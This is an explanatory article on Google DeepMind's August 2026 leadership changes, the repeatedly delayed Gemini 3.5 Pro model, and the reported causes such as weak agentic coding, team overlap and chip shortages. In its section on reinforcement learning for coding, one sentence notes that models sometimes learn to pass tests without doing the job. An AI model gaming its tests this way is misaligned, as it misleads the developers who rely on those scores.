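# Gemini model delays and Google DeepMind's August 2026 leadership changes

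## Google DeepMind, the Gemini models and the changes of 5 August 2026

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. It builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot, the AI answers in Google Search and the AI services Google sells to other businesses. In May 2026 Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship (a company's most capable general model), and promised it for June. Google missed that date and never released the model. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. The same day, it emerged that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with three colleagues to start a company. Press reports linked the changes to the late model, while Google gave other reasons. In the autumn Google moved on to Gemini 4.

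### DeepMind, Google Brain and the merger

Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. On 27 January 2014 Google confirmed that it was buying the company but declined to give the price. Press reports cited in AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) put it at $400 million to $500 million. The lab stayed in London and became known for its work on games and science. Its AlphaGo program beat the world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours. AlphaFold predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel Prize for that work in 2024.

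Google also had its own AI laboratory, Google Brain, inside its research division. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind every modern language model, and before late 2022 most people in the field regarded the company as the world leader in AI research (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Then OpenAI, a much smaller company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT. Google's management feared for the search business and declared a "code red", an internal emergency. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, later said that Google had also been working on a chatbot, but that it still had too many faults to release to the public.

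The merger followed in April 2023, when Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind* that the Brain team and DeepMind would become one unit with Hassabis as chief executive. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai and serving both the new unit and the rest of Google Research. His first big project was to be a series of powerful multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. These models became Gemini. In his own note (Google DeepMind, 2023), Hassabis wrote that the unit would create AI products across Google and Alphabet as well as doing research.

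Pichai widened the unit's remit twice in 2024. In April, as he wrote in *Building for our AI future*, Google moved all its model-building teams into Google DeepMind, which would supply models to product teams elsewhere in the company. In October, the team behind the Gemini chatbot app also moved under Hassabis, a change that Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, expected to bring new models into the app faster. Hassabis now ran the research, the model building and the main consumer product. This structure was simpler than the old one, but it left Google without a second team building large models, so a delay to a Gemini model affected Search, the app and cloud customers at once.

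Before Gemini 3 came out, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took on the additional title of chief AI architect, with the job of getting models into Google's products faster. Reuters reported that he would move from London to California and become a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai. For a time, he also continued to report to Hassabis as chief technology officer.

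### Tiers, version numbers and training

A Gemini model is a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text and other data that answers requests by producing text one token at a time. A token is roughly a short word or part of one. Companies measure and price the use of their models in tokens. Gemini 3 Pro could take in up to a million tokens at a time and write up to 64,000.

Google offers the models in tiers. The Pro models are large and the most capable, while the Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper to run. Outsiders cannot tell how much smaller the Flash models are. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, and Google did not disclose that number or the training methods for Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

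A whole version number marks a new generation, so Gemini 3 Pro was a new model. A decimal usually marks an improvement to an existing model, so Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro. Google updates the tiers separately, which caused some confusion in 2026. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May but never released a Gemini 3.5 Pro, so anyone who used "Gemini 3.5" that summer was using one of the small models.

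Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and largest, the model works through a very large body of data, predicting what comes next at each point, and the training software adjusts its parameters slightly when a prediction is wrong. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very good at following instructions. Post-training then shapes it for particular kinds of work, such as conversation or coding. Much of this second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards those that scored well. A company can redo post-training on the same pre-trained model, but a fault in pre-training may mean repeating the longest and most expensive run.

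### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's "code red"

After Google released the first version of Gemini in December 2023, users found historically false images and text in its output, and the company admitted that it had "missed the mark". Two years later, Google was ahead of its competitors.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, beginning with Gemini 3 Pro. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported that the model scored 1501 on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. That was the leaderboard's highest score. Gemini 3 Pro also took first place on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several standard tests and is run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. It scored 73. VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3 claiming the lead in math, science* reported that its predecessor, Gemini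 2.5 Pro, had scored 60, which left Google ninth, behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and two Chinese companies. Artificial Analysis noted that Google had never held the top place before.

An index like this leaves out much of what users care about, and a lead on it can last only weeks. Still, the voting results and test scores were consistent, and neither depended on Google's own testing. Gemini 3 Pro was by any reasonable standard a frontier model, meaning that its general capability was at or near the best available at the time.

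Google also released the model broadly, putting it into Search on the first day, which it had never done with a new Gemini, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*. By then, more than 650 million people were using the Gemini app at least once a month. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, so the gap between the two products was larger than the difference between these figures.

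OpenAI responded within a fortnight. On 1 December its chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" of his own and moved people and resources to improving ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed the memo through people familiar with it. Altman was willing to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). He also told staff that a new OpenAI model, due the following week, had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests.

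Google released its next Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 19 February 2026 as a preview, a version available to users before Google declares it finished. Gemini 3.5 Pro was supposed to replace it, but on 5 August, five and a half months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still Google's newest Pro model.

### Who took which post

Employees learned of the changes at the end of the London working day on Wednesday 5 August 2026, and Google published two of the messages to staff on its website. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis each described the new roles.

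| Person | Until 5 August 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind; head of Isomorphic Labs | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet; head of Isomorphic Labs |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind; Google's chief AI architect | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind; Google's chief AI architect |
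| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google | Co-founder and chief executive of Discovery Loop |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Senior fellow at Google | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Oriol Vinyals | Vice president at Google DeepMind; co-lead of Gemini | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Quoc Le | Google researcher; co-founder of Google Brain | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |

Hassabis wrote that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities". As chair he would advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from London, and work with Pichai on strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas. He would also give more time to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. The title of Alphabet chief scientist was new, according to Euronext's *Google shakes AI leadership, DeepMind chief shifts role*. It is separate from Dean's old post as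 chief scientist of Google, for which Pichai named no successor in his message.

Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for outside developers. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years, had started its deep learning team and had led early successes such as WaveNet, a system that generates speech. Google left the title of chief executive vacant, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. The lab's head now worked at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, instead of in London. Kavukcuoglu had already held the same rank and reported directly to Pichai as chief AI architect, but he no longer answered to Hassabis for anything, and the whole unit now answered to him.

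Hassabis played down the handover of Gemini, writing that the models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". Kavukcuoglu told staff in his own memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), that his main concern was the clearest possible path to delivering the planned Gemini models.

Pichai and Hassabis both praised the state of the business. The Gemini app had passed 950 million monthly users, up from 650 million the previous November, and Pichai pointed to high demand for Flash. Hassabis mentioned Gemini 4, then unreleased, but neither man mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro. Reporters did so the same afternoon. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the model was months behind its June target and put the fall in Alphabet's share price on the news at around 5%. Euronext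 put it at 4%.

### Discovery Loop

Dean had been at Google for 27 years. Pichai's message named only Dean and Ghemawat as leaving, and the press reported the other two departures. Vinyals's departure affected Gemini most directly, because he was one of the people leading the models' development, as 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* pointed out.

Their company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, a business with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its purpose is to automate research. The founders want AI systems to run the cycle in which a scientist or engineer has an idea, tests it, studies the result and uses it to choose the next test. They chose machine learning as the first field and their own company as the first customer, as Jacobs and Dean explained in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*. Using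 AI models to improve AI models, with less human work in each round, is called recursive self-improvement, a goal the large laboratories share. Dean told *The New York Times* that outside a public company the team could make choices that were not purely in its financial interest.

The four had already shown their plans to Radical Ventures, one of the two lead investors, a few weeks before the announcement. Alphabet became a founding investor in their new company. Google supplies its cloud computing and agreed to work with it on the systems that machine learning runs on.

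Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* on 2 December that the start-up had raised $1.2 billion, with Alphabet among the investors, and that 43 people worked there. By then, its software had run more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement on the company's own models and infrastructure. Dean also said the team's output per person was at least ten times what its members had seen elsewhere, but he did not say which metrics he used.

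## How the release date of Gemini 3.5 Pro slipped

Google gave only one release date for Gemini 3.5 Pro, in May 2026. Every later date came from press reports, mostly citing anonymous sources. Articles written that summer often did not distinguish Google's date from those in press reports, so they disagree about how long the delay was and how many deadlines Google missed.

### The June promise

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May at I/O, its annual developer conference. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, told the audience that Google was already using Gemini 3.5 Pro internally and that "it will be coming next month". He had gone slightly further at a press briefing before the conference, saying that Google was still testing and refining the model but that "it will roll out to everyone next month", according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026).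 Google was more cautious in a blog post on the day of the conference, writing that it looked forward to rolling the model out the next month, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*.

Selected partners tested Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer, but Pichai had promised a general release.

Many people had expected Google to unveil the model even sooner, at I/O itself, according to a later Bloomberg report cited in Android Authority's *Google’s next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026). Google had not set that date, but the expectation probably affected how the press measured the delay.

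### From June to July

In late June Business Insider reported that the launch had moved to July. IT之家 (IT Home), a Chinese technology news site, summarised the story on 25 June in *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026). According to Business Insider's source, Google wanted more time to adjust the model and gather feedback from early testers, especially examples from real business use. Some users could already try the model through LMArena and Antigravity, Google's tool for building software with AI agents. Google had also taken account of complaints about 3.5 Flash, including that it used up tokens too quickly.

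Bloomberg's account of the same period, published in July, suggested a more serious problem than a routine delay of a few weeks. It reported that Google changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, and that the results were disappointing. Li (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, inferred from the timing that development had been reset in some way between I/O and the missed launch. The two accounts can both be true, since Google could have collected feedback and retrained the model at the same time. But if Google was still changing the training data in late June, it was not about to release a finished model that month.

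June ended without the model, and Google did not announce the July target or any other release date. Search Engine Journal found that the release notes for Gemini's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses the models) still had no entry for 3.5 Pro in mid-July.

A user called Harshith posted screenshots showing Gemini 3.5 Pro on the LMArena site in July, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). He reported that the model disappeared after 30 minutes, when he had completed only one test. If the screenshots are genuine, Google had a version fit for outsiders to test, but they don't show that a release was close.

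By then a more exact date was circulating. Enterprise DNA's *Gemini 3.5 Pro*, a 19 July news item on a site for business users of AI, gave the planned launch date as 17 July and credited the website TechTimes. The item is a weak source. Enterprise DNA described the latest delay as "confirmed" on 15 and 16 July, although Google had confirmed only that it was testing the model. It also cited TechTimes and 9to5Google for the claim that Google had scrapped the original model and restarted pre-training, which goes well beyond the reset that Li, 9to5Google's editor-in-chief, inferred. Search Engine Journal had already warned that any circulating date came from reporting, not from Google. Still, Nolan also referred to a missed date in mid-July, so Google may well have had an internal target around then.

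### Bloomberg's report and the fall in Alphabet's shares

On Thursday 16 July Bloomberg reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule while Google tried to improve it, particularly at coding. Its reporters, Julia Love and Davey Alba, cited ten current and former employees, who asked not to be named. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% after the report, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals*.

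Investors could already see that the model was late, because the June deadline had passed more than two weeks earlier. They then learned that Google's latest attempt to improve the model had disappointed, which made it less likely to launch soon.

Google gave no date in its reply. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model and other models with partners, and that it was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". According to a longer version of the statement in eWeek, this engagement concerned model testing and "broader frameworks".

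Google did not say that its talks with the US government were holding up 3.5 Pro, and Bloomberg's sources pointed to coding. The mention of the government could still suggest that Google was waiting for officials to clear the model. The government had affected models from two competitors that summer. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 the week before, after a delay that followed government requests over national security. Anthropic had disabled its two most advanced models after an export control order of 12 June, and the government lifted those curbs in late June.

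Google next commented on the release on Tuesday 21 July, when it announced three smaller models in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. It wrote that partners were testing Gemini 3.5 Pro and that it planned to make the model broadly available "as soon as it's ready", and added that it looked forward to releasing it "soon". Google no longer named a release month, as it had in May. It also disclosed that it had begun pre-training Gemini 4.

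By midday on 21 July Alphabet's shares were down 0.8% for the day and nearly 6% since the previous Thursday, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). Axios did not give a starting price, so it is unclear whether the 6% includes the first day's drop of nearly 3%. Nor did it attribute the whole fall to the model, and other news can move a share price over several trading days. The drop on 16 July is better evidence of how investors took the delay, because it came straight after Bloomberg's report. (The fall on 5 August, after the leadership changes, was a separate one.)

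On Alphabet's second-quarter earnings call, Pichai told investors he was excited about Google's progress at the frontier and confident that the Gemini models would keep a leading position. IT之家 quoted these remarks in August but reported no new release date for 3.5 Pro.

### August and September

Google gave the same account after Hassabis stepped down. A spokesperson told Nolan, whose article came out on 10 August, that Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro and had also begun work on the generation after it. This seems to be the last time Google described the model's status to the press.

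Shao (2026) reported in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* that Google's website still listed the model as "coming soon" on 3 September. This is weak evidence that Google still planned a release, since the page may have been out of date. Shao also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had discarded internal candidates for the model because they did not improve enough on Flash.

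Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first only for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, wrote that the model Pichai had promised for June "never came out". Mills said only that this model was "widely expected to be Gemini 3.5 Pro", but Pichai had identified it as 3.5 Pro on stage.

The list of Gemini announcements on Google DeepMind's website also has no entry for the release of a Gemini 3.5 Pro. It runs from 3.6 Flash in July, through 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, to Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon.

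### How many deadlines Google missed

Nolan wrote that the model had missed three release deadlines, but named only June and "another mid-July date". Enterprise DNA had also counted three, about three weeks earlier. The known dates, including the early expectation about I/O, are these:

| Date | Where it came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| I/O, 19 May | A general expectation, which Bloomberg reported and Android Authority relayed | Google announced the model but did not release it |
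| June | A public promise by Pichai | Missed |
| July | Business Insider's unnamed source, relayed by IT之家 | Missed |
| Mid-July | Nolan; Enterprise DNA put it at 17 July | Missed |

There are two ways to count three deadlines. One is to count July and 17 July separately, as Enterprise DNA seems to have done in its timeline, which runs from the June target to a move to July and then to 17 July. But the later report probably just made the July target more exact. The other way is to add I/O to June and mid-July. That would treat an expectation as a deadline, since there is no report that Google had told anyone outside the company to expect a release in May.

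Nolan may have had another internal date in mind, since any of the three current DeepMind engineers and one former employee she interviewed could have known of one. Her article does not give such a date, so the third deadline cannot be established. The evidence supports two missed deadlines, a public promise for June and a reported internal target for July.

The length of the delay is uncertain for a similar reason. Bloomberg described the model as "months behind schedule" on 16 July, only 16 days after the end of June. Even counting from 1 June, the earliest day that would have kept Pichai's promise, the model was about six weeks late. Bloomberg's description makes more sense if the delay is counted from I/O, which was 58 days before 16 July, or measured against an internal schedule that Google never published.

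When Hassabis stepped down on 5 August, the model was a little over nine weeks late counting from the beginning of June and five weeks late counting from the end. "Two months late" was therefore correct by the first count but too high by the second. Counting from the end of June, the delay reached two months at the end of August and stood at three months when Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon.

### Whether Google cancelled the model

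SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wrote on 7 August that Google had "silently canceled" Gemini 3.5 Pro and was promoting Gemini 4 instead (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*). The firm dated the cancellation to some time after 9 July, when it had sent clients a note that still described 3.5 Pro as upcoming. Google appears never to have announced a cancellation.

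They made the claim in passing and attributed it to no one. The firm follows Google's AI business closely, and some of its clients pay for that research, so it may have had a good source. But in the same post, Kan and colleagues fiercely attack Google's prospects and put its chances of building a leading model again at zero. Four days later, IT之家 repeated the claim more cautiously, saying that Google "may" have shelved the model internally.

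Google's statement to Nolan that the model was still in testing around 10 August is evidence against a cancellation by 7 August. However, a company can let partners keep testing a model it no longer intends to release, so the statement could be true even if Google had already decided not to release the model. The *Wall Street Journal*'s report about discarded candidates gives SemiAnalysis some support, because it shows that Google was willing to drop versions of the model, but Google could have gone on to train another candidate.

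Gemini 3.5 Pro's failure to appear also does not show whether Google cancelled it in July. The team could equally have kept trying until Gemini 4 was nearly ready and then had no reason to release an older model. In July, Google described the two projects as running in parallel and did not present Gemini 4 as a substitute. By the end of September, Gemini 4 Argon had taken the place at the top of Google's range meant for 3.5 Pro, and Google had still not explained what had happened to the earlier model.

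## Why Gemini 3.5 Pro was held back

Google never publicly explained why it held Gemini 3.5 Pro back, and the reported causes come mostly from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's July report drew on ten current and former employees, and a week later Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* drew on half a dozen. In August, Nolan spoke to four, and Cai (2026) interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development for Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. Some sources may have talked to more than one outlet, so adding these numbers together could count people twice. Bloomberg's ten described frustration inside the company, as Search Engine Journal noted, but only one described the failed attempt to fix the model in late June.

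All four outlets mention Gemini's weak coding, and Google has partly admitted it. There is less evidence for the other causes, and some of them explain the weak coding better than the delay.

### How a lab trains agentic coding

Agentic coding is software work in which a model plans, edits files, runs tools and corrects its mistakes over many steps. Pre-training alone does not teach a model to do this well, because the training data contains a huge amount of finished code but much less of the work that goes into it, such as finding the right file in a large project, running the program, reading an error message and trying something else.

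Labs therefore train this skill largely through reinforcement learning. They give the model a task in a software project, such as fixing a known bug, along with tools for editing files and running commands. When the model finishes, automatic tests check whether the software now behaves correctly, and the result is the score. Because nobody has to grade each attempt by hand, the lab can repeat the exercise on a vast scale.

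This takes a lot of computing power, because a single attempt can run to hundreds of steps. A pass or fail at the end also reveals little about which step went wrong, and models sometimes learn to pass the tests without doing the job. Even a model that does the job may have trained only on tidy, well-defined problems, and can then do badly on a vague request in old, messy code.

A popular coding product helps with that last problem. Developers use it for real work, and they show whether the model succeeded by keeping a change, undoing it or asking again. The lab can study these records to find where its model fails and, if its terms of service allow, turn them into new training tasks. A better model then attracts more developers, who produce more data. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive, said in The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a reprint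 of an April Bloomberg article, that a company that wins at coding this year gets the raw data it needs to win at model capability next year.

### The coding shortfall

The day after Google released 3.5 Flash, Pichai said in *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), an interview on the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork, that Google's models were very capable in text, voice and general reasoning. But he thought Google was "a bit behind at this moment" in agentic coding, following instructions and long tasks. He said Gemini was good at producing the visible part of a website in one go, but lagged on long-running tasks in the complicated code that serious developers work with.

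He attributed this partly to a lack of data. Google had lacked a product like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that could send developers' work back to the lab. He also mentioned Cursor, another company's code editor, as a source of such data for Anthropic. By then Google had Antigravity, launched in 2025 after a $2.4 billion deal for staff and technology from the start-up Windsurf. Pichai said that Antigravity's use inside Google was doubling every week and helping to improve the models. Internal use is probably a limited substitute for outside customers, though, because Google's code looks very different from most code other developers write.

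Pichai's admission is strong evidence because he made it on the record, against his company's interest, and before there was a missed deadline to excuse. But he was talking about Google's models in general, and a day earlier he had promised 3.5 Pro for June, so he presumably expected it to be good enough by then. Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Is ‘A Bit Behind’ On Agentic Coding* noted that Google had not said whether the new model would narrow the gap. *Google Delayed the Gemini 3.5 Pro AI Model* (2026) suggested that Google was holding the model back to improve its coding. This was a reporter's guess, but it came about two months before Bloomberg's sources gave the same reason.

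Three of the DeepMind engineers who talked to Nolan blamed the delays on Google's failure to make coding a priority. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. A DeepMind employee who had worked on model training told Axios much the same, but may have been one of Nolan's sources. Google's spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic work, and said its teams were focused on it.

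The engineers were judging with hindsight. In the summer of 2025 ChatGPT threatened Google's largest business, and the focus on general ability helped Gemini 3 take the lead in November. The drawback became clear only in the following months, as Anthropic and OpenAI built large businesses on coding. They also used the same technology for other work. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, lets people who can't program hand over jobs such as organising files or drafting documents. A flagship weak at agentic coding would therefore also have been weak at much of the office work that companies wanted to buy AI for.

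Pichai rejected the idea that Google had spread itself too thin. He told Hard Fork that a company of its size could focus on several things at once, and that all the labs were responding to the same turning point in coding.

The most direct evidence about 3.5 Pro comes from two people who told Cai that Google delayed the flagship after internal tests showed it still lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding. Bloomberg's single source on the late-June change of training data said that at least one attempt to fix this had disappointing results. It is unclear which stage of training Google changed. Bloomberg published the result about three weeks later, and pre-training a large model usually takes months, so Google probably used the new data in a later stage or a smaller trial. A complete restart of pre-training, which one business site reported in July, is therefore a less likely explanation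 for this particular setback.

Google may also have held Pro back because the candidates improved too little on Flash, as the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of discarded candidates suggests. A Pro model costs more to run than a Flash model, so customers have little reason to pay for it unless it is clearly better. Google also kept improving Flash that summer, which raised the standard for each new Pro candidate. Shao's summary of the report does not give the number of discarded candidates or the number of sources the *Journal* had.

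The *Journal*'s report is compatible with the coding explanation, since coding was one of the things Google had worked on in Flash, but it could also mean that the large model had a broader problem. Li noted in July that nobody outside Google knew how the model performed in other fields. SemiAnalysis had passed on a harsher rumour to clients that month, according to *谷歌放弃AI三强前沿争霸* (博阳, 2026), a Chinese account of the firm's August post. The rumour was that 3.5 Pro was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from the previous November, and worse than the Chinese model GLM 5.2. Such gossip deserves little weight on its own, but it is consistent with the internal tests that Reuters' sources described.

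Google did not confirm or deny to Bloomberg that coding was the problem. Its spokesperson replied that the company was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models", according to eWeek.

### The coding strike team and Brin's push

Google was trying to improve its models' coding well before it promised Gemini 3.5 Pro. The *Journal* reported, again according to Shao, that the company had directed more researchers' time and computing power to coding since the beginning of 2026. In April DeepMind formed a coding "strike team", according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which summarised a report by the technology news site The Information. Sebastian Borgeaud, an engineer who had previously run pre-training for Google's models, led the team. It concentrated on long, complex jobs such as writing new software from scratch, in which a model has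 to read files and work out what the user wants. DeepMind formed the team partly because Google's own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better.

Kavukcuoglu and Google co-founder Sergey Brin were directly involved. Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* attributed this to one source, but Brin's internal memo supports it. He wrote that Google must "urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and make its models the "primary developers" of code. He also required every engineer on Gemini to use Google's internal agents for complex tasks. Google ranked its teams by how much they used Jetski, an internal coding tool.

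Brin also urged hundreds of employees to move faster at a town hall in April, according to one person who spoke to Cai. Anthropic had just extended its lead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model. Brin no longer held an executive title, but as co-founder he could influence where resources went, and the same person said he pushed them towards recursive self-improvement. He saw coding as a step towards this. A strong coding agent, working with AI that could do mathematics and run experiments, might eventually take over much of the work of AI researchers. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about Brin's role.

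As part of the repair, Google was training more models on its internal code. It could use these models in-house but not release them, so they could not replace 3.5 Pro, though they might speed up the engineers building it.

Brin also met resistance. According to former employees cited in The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*, which summarised Bloomberg's July report, competing factions hampered the effort, as did engineers who thought important code would meet Google's standards only if people still wrote it.

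The Information later reported that Google was reorganising the strike team, which was by then a few months old. Google gave what had started as a short-term group a formal structure, and wanted it to change how the company trained its models and to cover other work, such as making presentations, as well as coding. Google may have concluded that the first approach was not working well enough, although Anthropic and OpenAI were also extending their coding tools to other office work. The team had started in April and had at most three months to improve a model that Google had promised for June, while competitors had been collecting data from their coding products since the year before.

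### Overlapping teams and slow approvals

In April, Gemini's coding abilities were spread across half a dozen products, including Gemini Code Assist, Gemini CLI, AI Studio, Firebase Studio, Jules and Antigravity, according to The Star. One person said that DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and two other parts of Google were all pursuing AI coding in different ways. Kathy Korevec, who had overseen Jules, made a similar complaint under her own name after leaving that month for OpenAI, a competitor. She wrote that she had seen smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways, and called this a problem of systems rather than talent.

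Google did not really dispute the overlap. A spokesperson said Kavukcuoglu was working to combine the internal coding tools under Antigravity, and by July the company said it had moved most of its developer tools there.

If having too many products delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, the most likely reason is that it limited the lab's data. Google's outside users may have been scattered over six tools, so that no single tool gave the lab the steady stream of real work that Anthropic got from Claude Code. Pichai's remark that Google lacked the right product fits this explanation, even though Google had several products.

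Google's engineers also faced obstacles to using AI tools. Google barred most employees from using Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, citing security, although three former employees said that some DeepMind teams, including people working on Gemini, used Claude Code. One former employee said that Google considered AI use in performance reviews, yet engineers who tried the internal tools often ran into limits on computing capacity.

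Google answered such criticism with figures on AI use. It said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from about 50% in February. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced an April exchange in which a critic called Google's engineering "utterly mediocre" and a reply on Google's behalf said that more than 40,000 of the company's software engineers used agentic coding every week. These figures indicate that the tools were widely used, but they don't measure how much faster work on Gemini became.

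Slow approvals are a more direct explanation for a late release. According to Android Authority, Bloomberg's July report described several layers of stakeholders involved in preparing a model. Current and former employees blamed this structure and the overlapping projects for slowing development, as Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* also reported. Four of Cai's sources agreed that bureaucracy made Google slower than its competitors to release models. Google declined to comment on this to Reuters, but effectively denied it in its reply to Bloomberg about shipping quickly.

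Google had a point, since it released several smaller models while 3.5 Pro was delayed. A flagship may need approval from more people than a Flash model does, so the process could still have delayed it somewhat. But if the model was failing Google's internal tests, a faster process would only have led Google to decide sooner not to release it. Bureaucracy probably did more harm earlier, when the company was deciding what to work on. Two of Cai's sources said that disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, along with limited computing capacity, had left fewer resources for coding.

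### Competition for chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). DeepMind needs them to train models, Google needs them to run its products, and Google Cloud rents them to other companies. Reinforcement learning on long coding tasks takes many chips, so a shortage could easily have slowed the work that 3.5 Pro needed most.

Google was short of computing capacity. In June it limited how much Meta could use Gemini because demand exceeded capacity, according to a *Financial Times* story cited in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026). Meta told its staff to save tokens. Google had also tightened limits on its own users after releasing 3.5 Flash, to avoid outages. Both cases concern chips used to run finished models, but chips in use for that are not available for training.

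The evidence of a dispute between DeepMind and Google Cloud is thinner. One of Cai's sources said that senior leaders in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to ease tensions with DeepMind over TPUs. SemiAnalysis went much further in its August post. According to 博阳, it described constant friction between the Gemini and cloud divisions over chip quotas, and declared Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, the winner. It also accused DeepMind of allocating its computing power very inefficiently, which, if true, means that more chips would not have solved the whole problem.

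Pichai had denied any such conflict in May, when Hard Fork's hosts asked why Google sold TPU capacity to its competitors instead of keeping it for its own models. He said neither use constrained the other as long as Google could make enough chips. He argued that Google planned its cloud capacity separately and would not have ordered those chips without cloud customers to pay for them. He added that Anthropic's researchers helped Google design better TPUs by using them. Besides renting chips to Anthropic, whose coding tools Google's own engineers envied, Google had invested billions of dollars in the company.

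His answer depended on Google having enough chips, which it did not. In July Pichai told financial analysts that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease constraints on the TPUs it needed for training, products and customers. In an interview published on 20 October, he said that DeepMind's frontier research had priority for computing capacity, even though this could limit Google Cloud's sales in the short term, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. If research already had priority in the spring, Google Cloud can hardly have deprived Gemini of chips. If Google introduced the rule after the August changes, that suggests management had come to see the earlier allocation as a problem.

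Either way, the chip shortage did not stop work on large models. Google had begun pre-training Gemini 4 by 21 July, while 3.5 Pro was still unfinished. But the shortage did force the company to choose between projects, and in 2025 it seems to have put others ahead of coding.

### Low morale and the Pentagon contract

On 23 July Axios, citing half a dozen current and former employees, reported that poor morale was contributing to DeepMind's late releases. Some linked the poor morale to Google's military work, while others blamed burnout from always feeling one step behind. All four people who spoke to Nolan also said that the delays and the sense of having to catch up again had hurt morale.

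One of Nolan's engineers described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people do burn out under such constant pressure. Some employees also felt Hassabis was remote, unlike Brin, whom they saw working closely with the Gemini teams. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. On the workload, it replied that competition in AI was fierce and that some of its researchers had spoken enthusiastically in public about their jobs.

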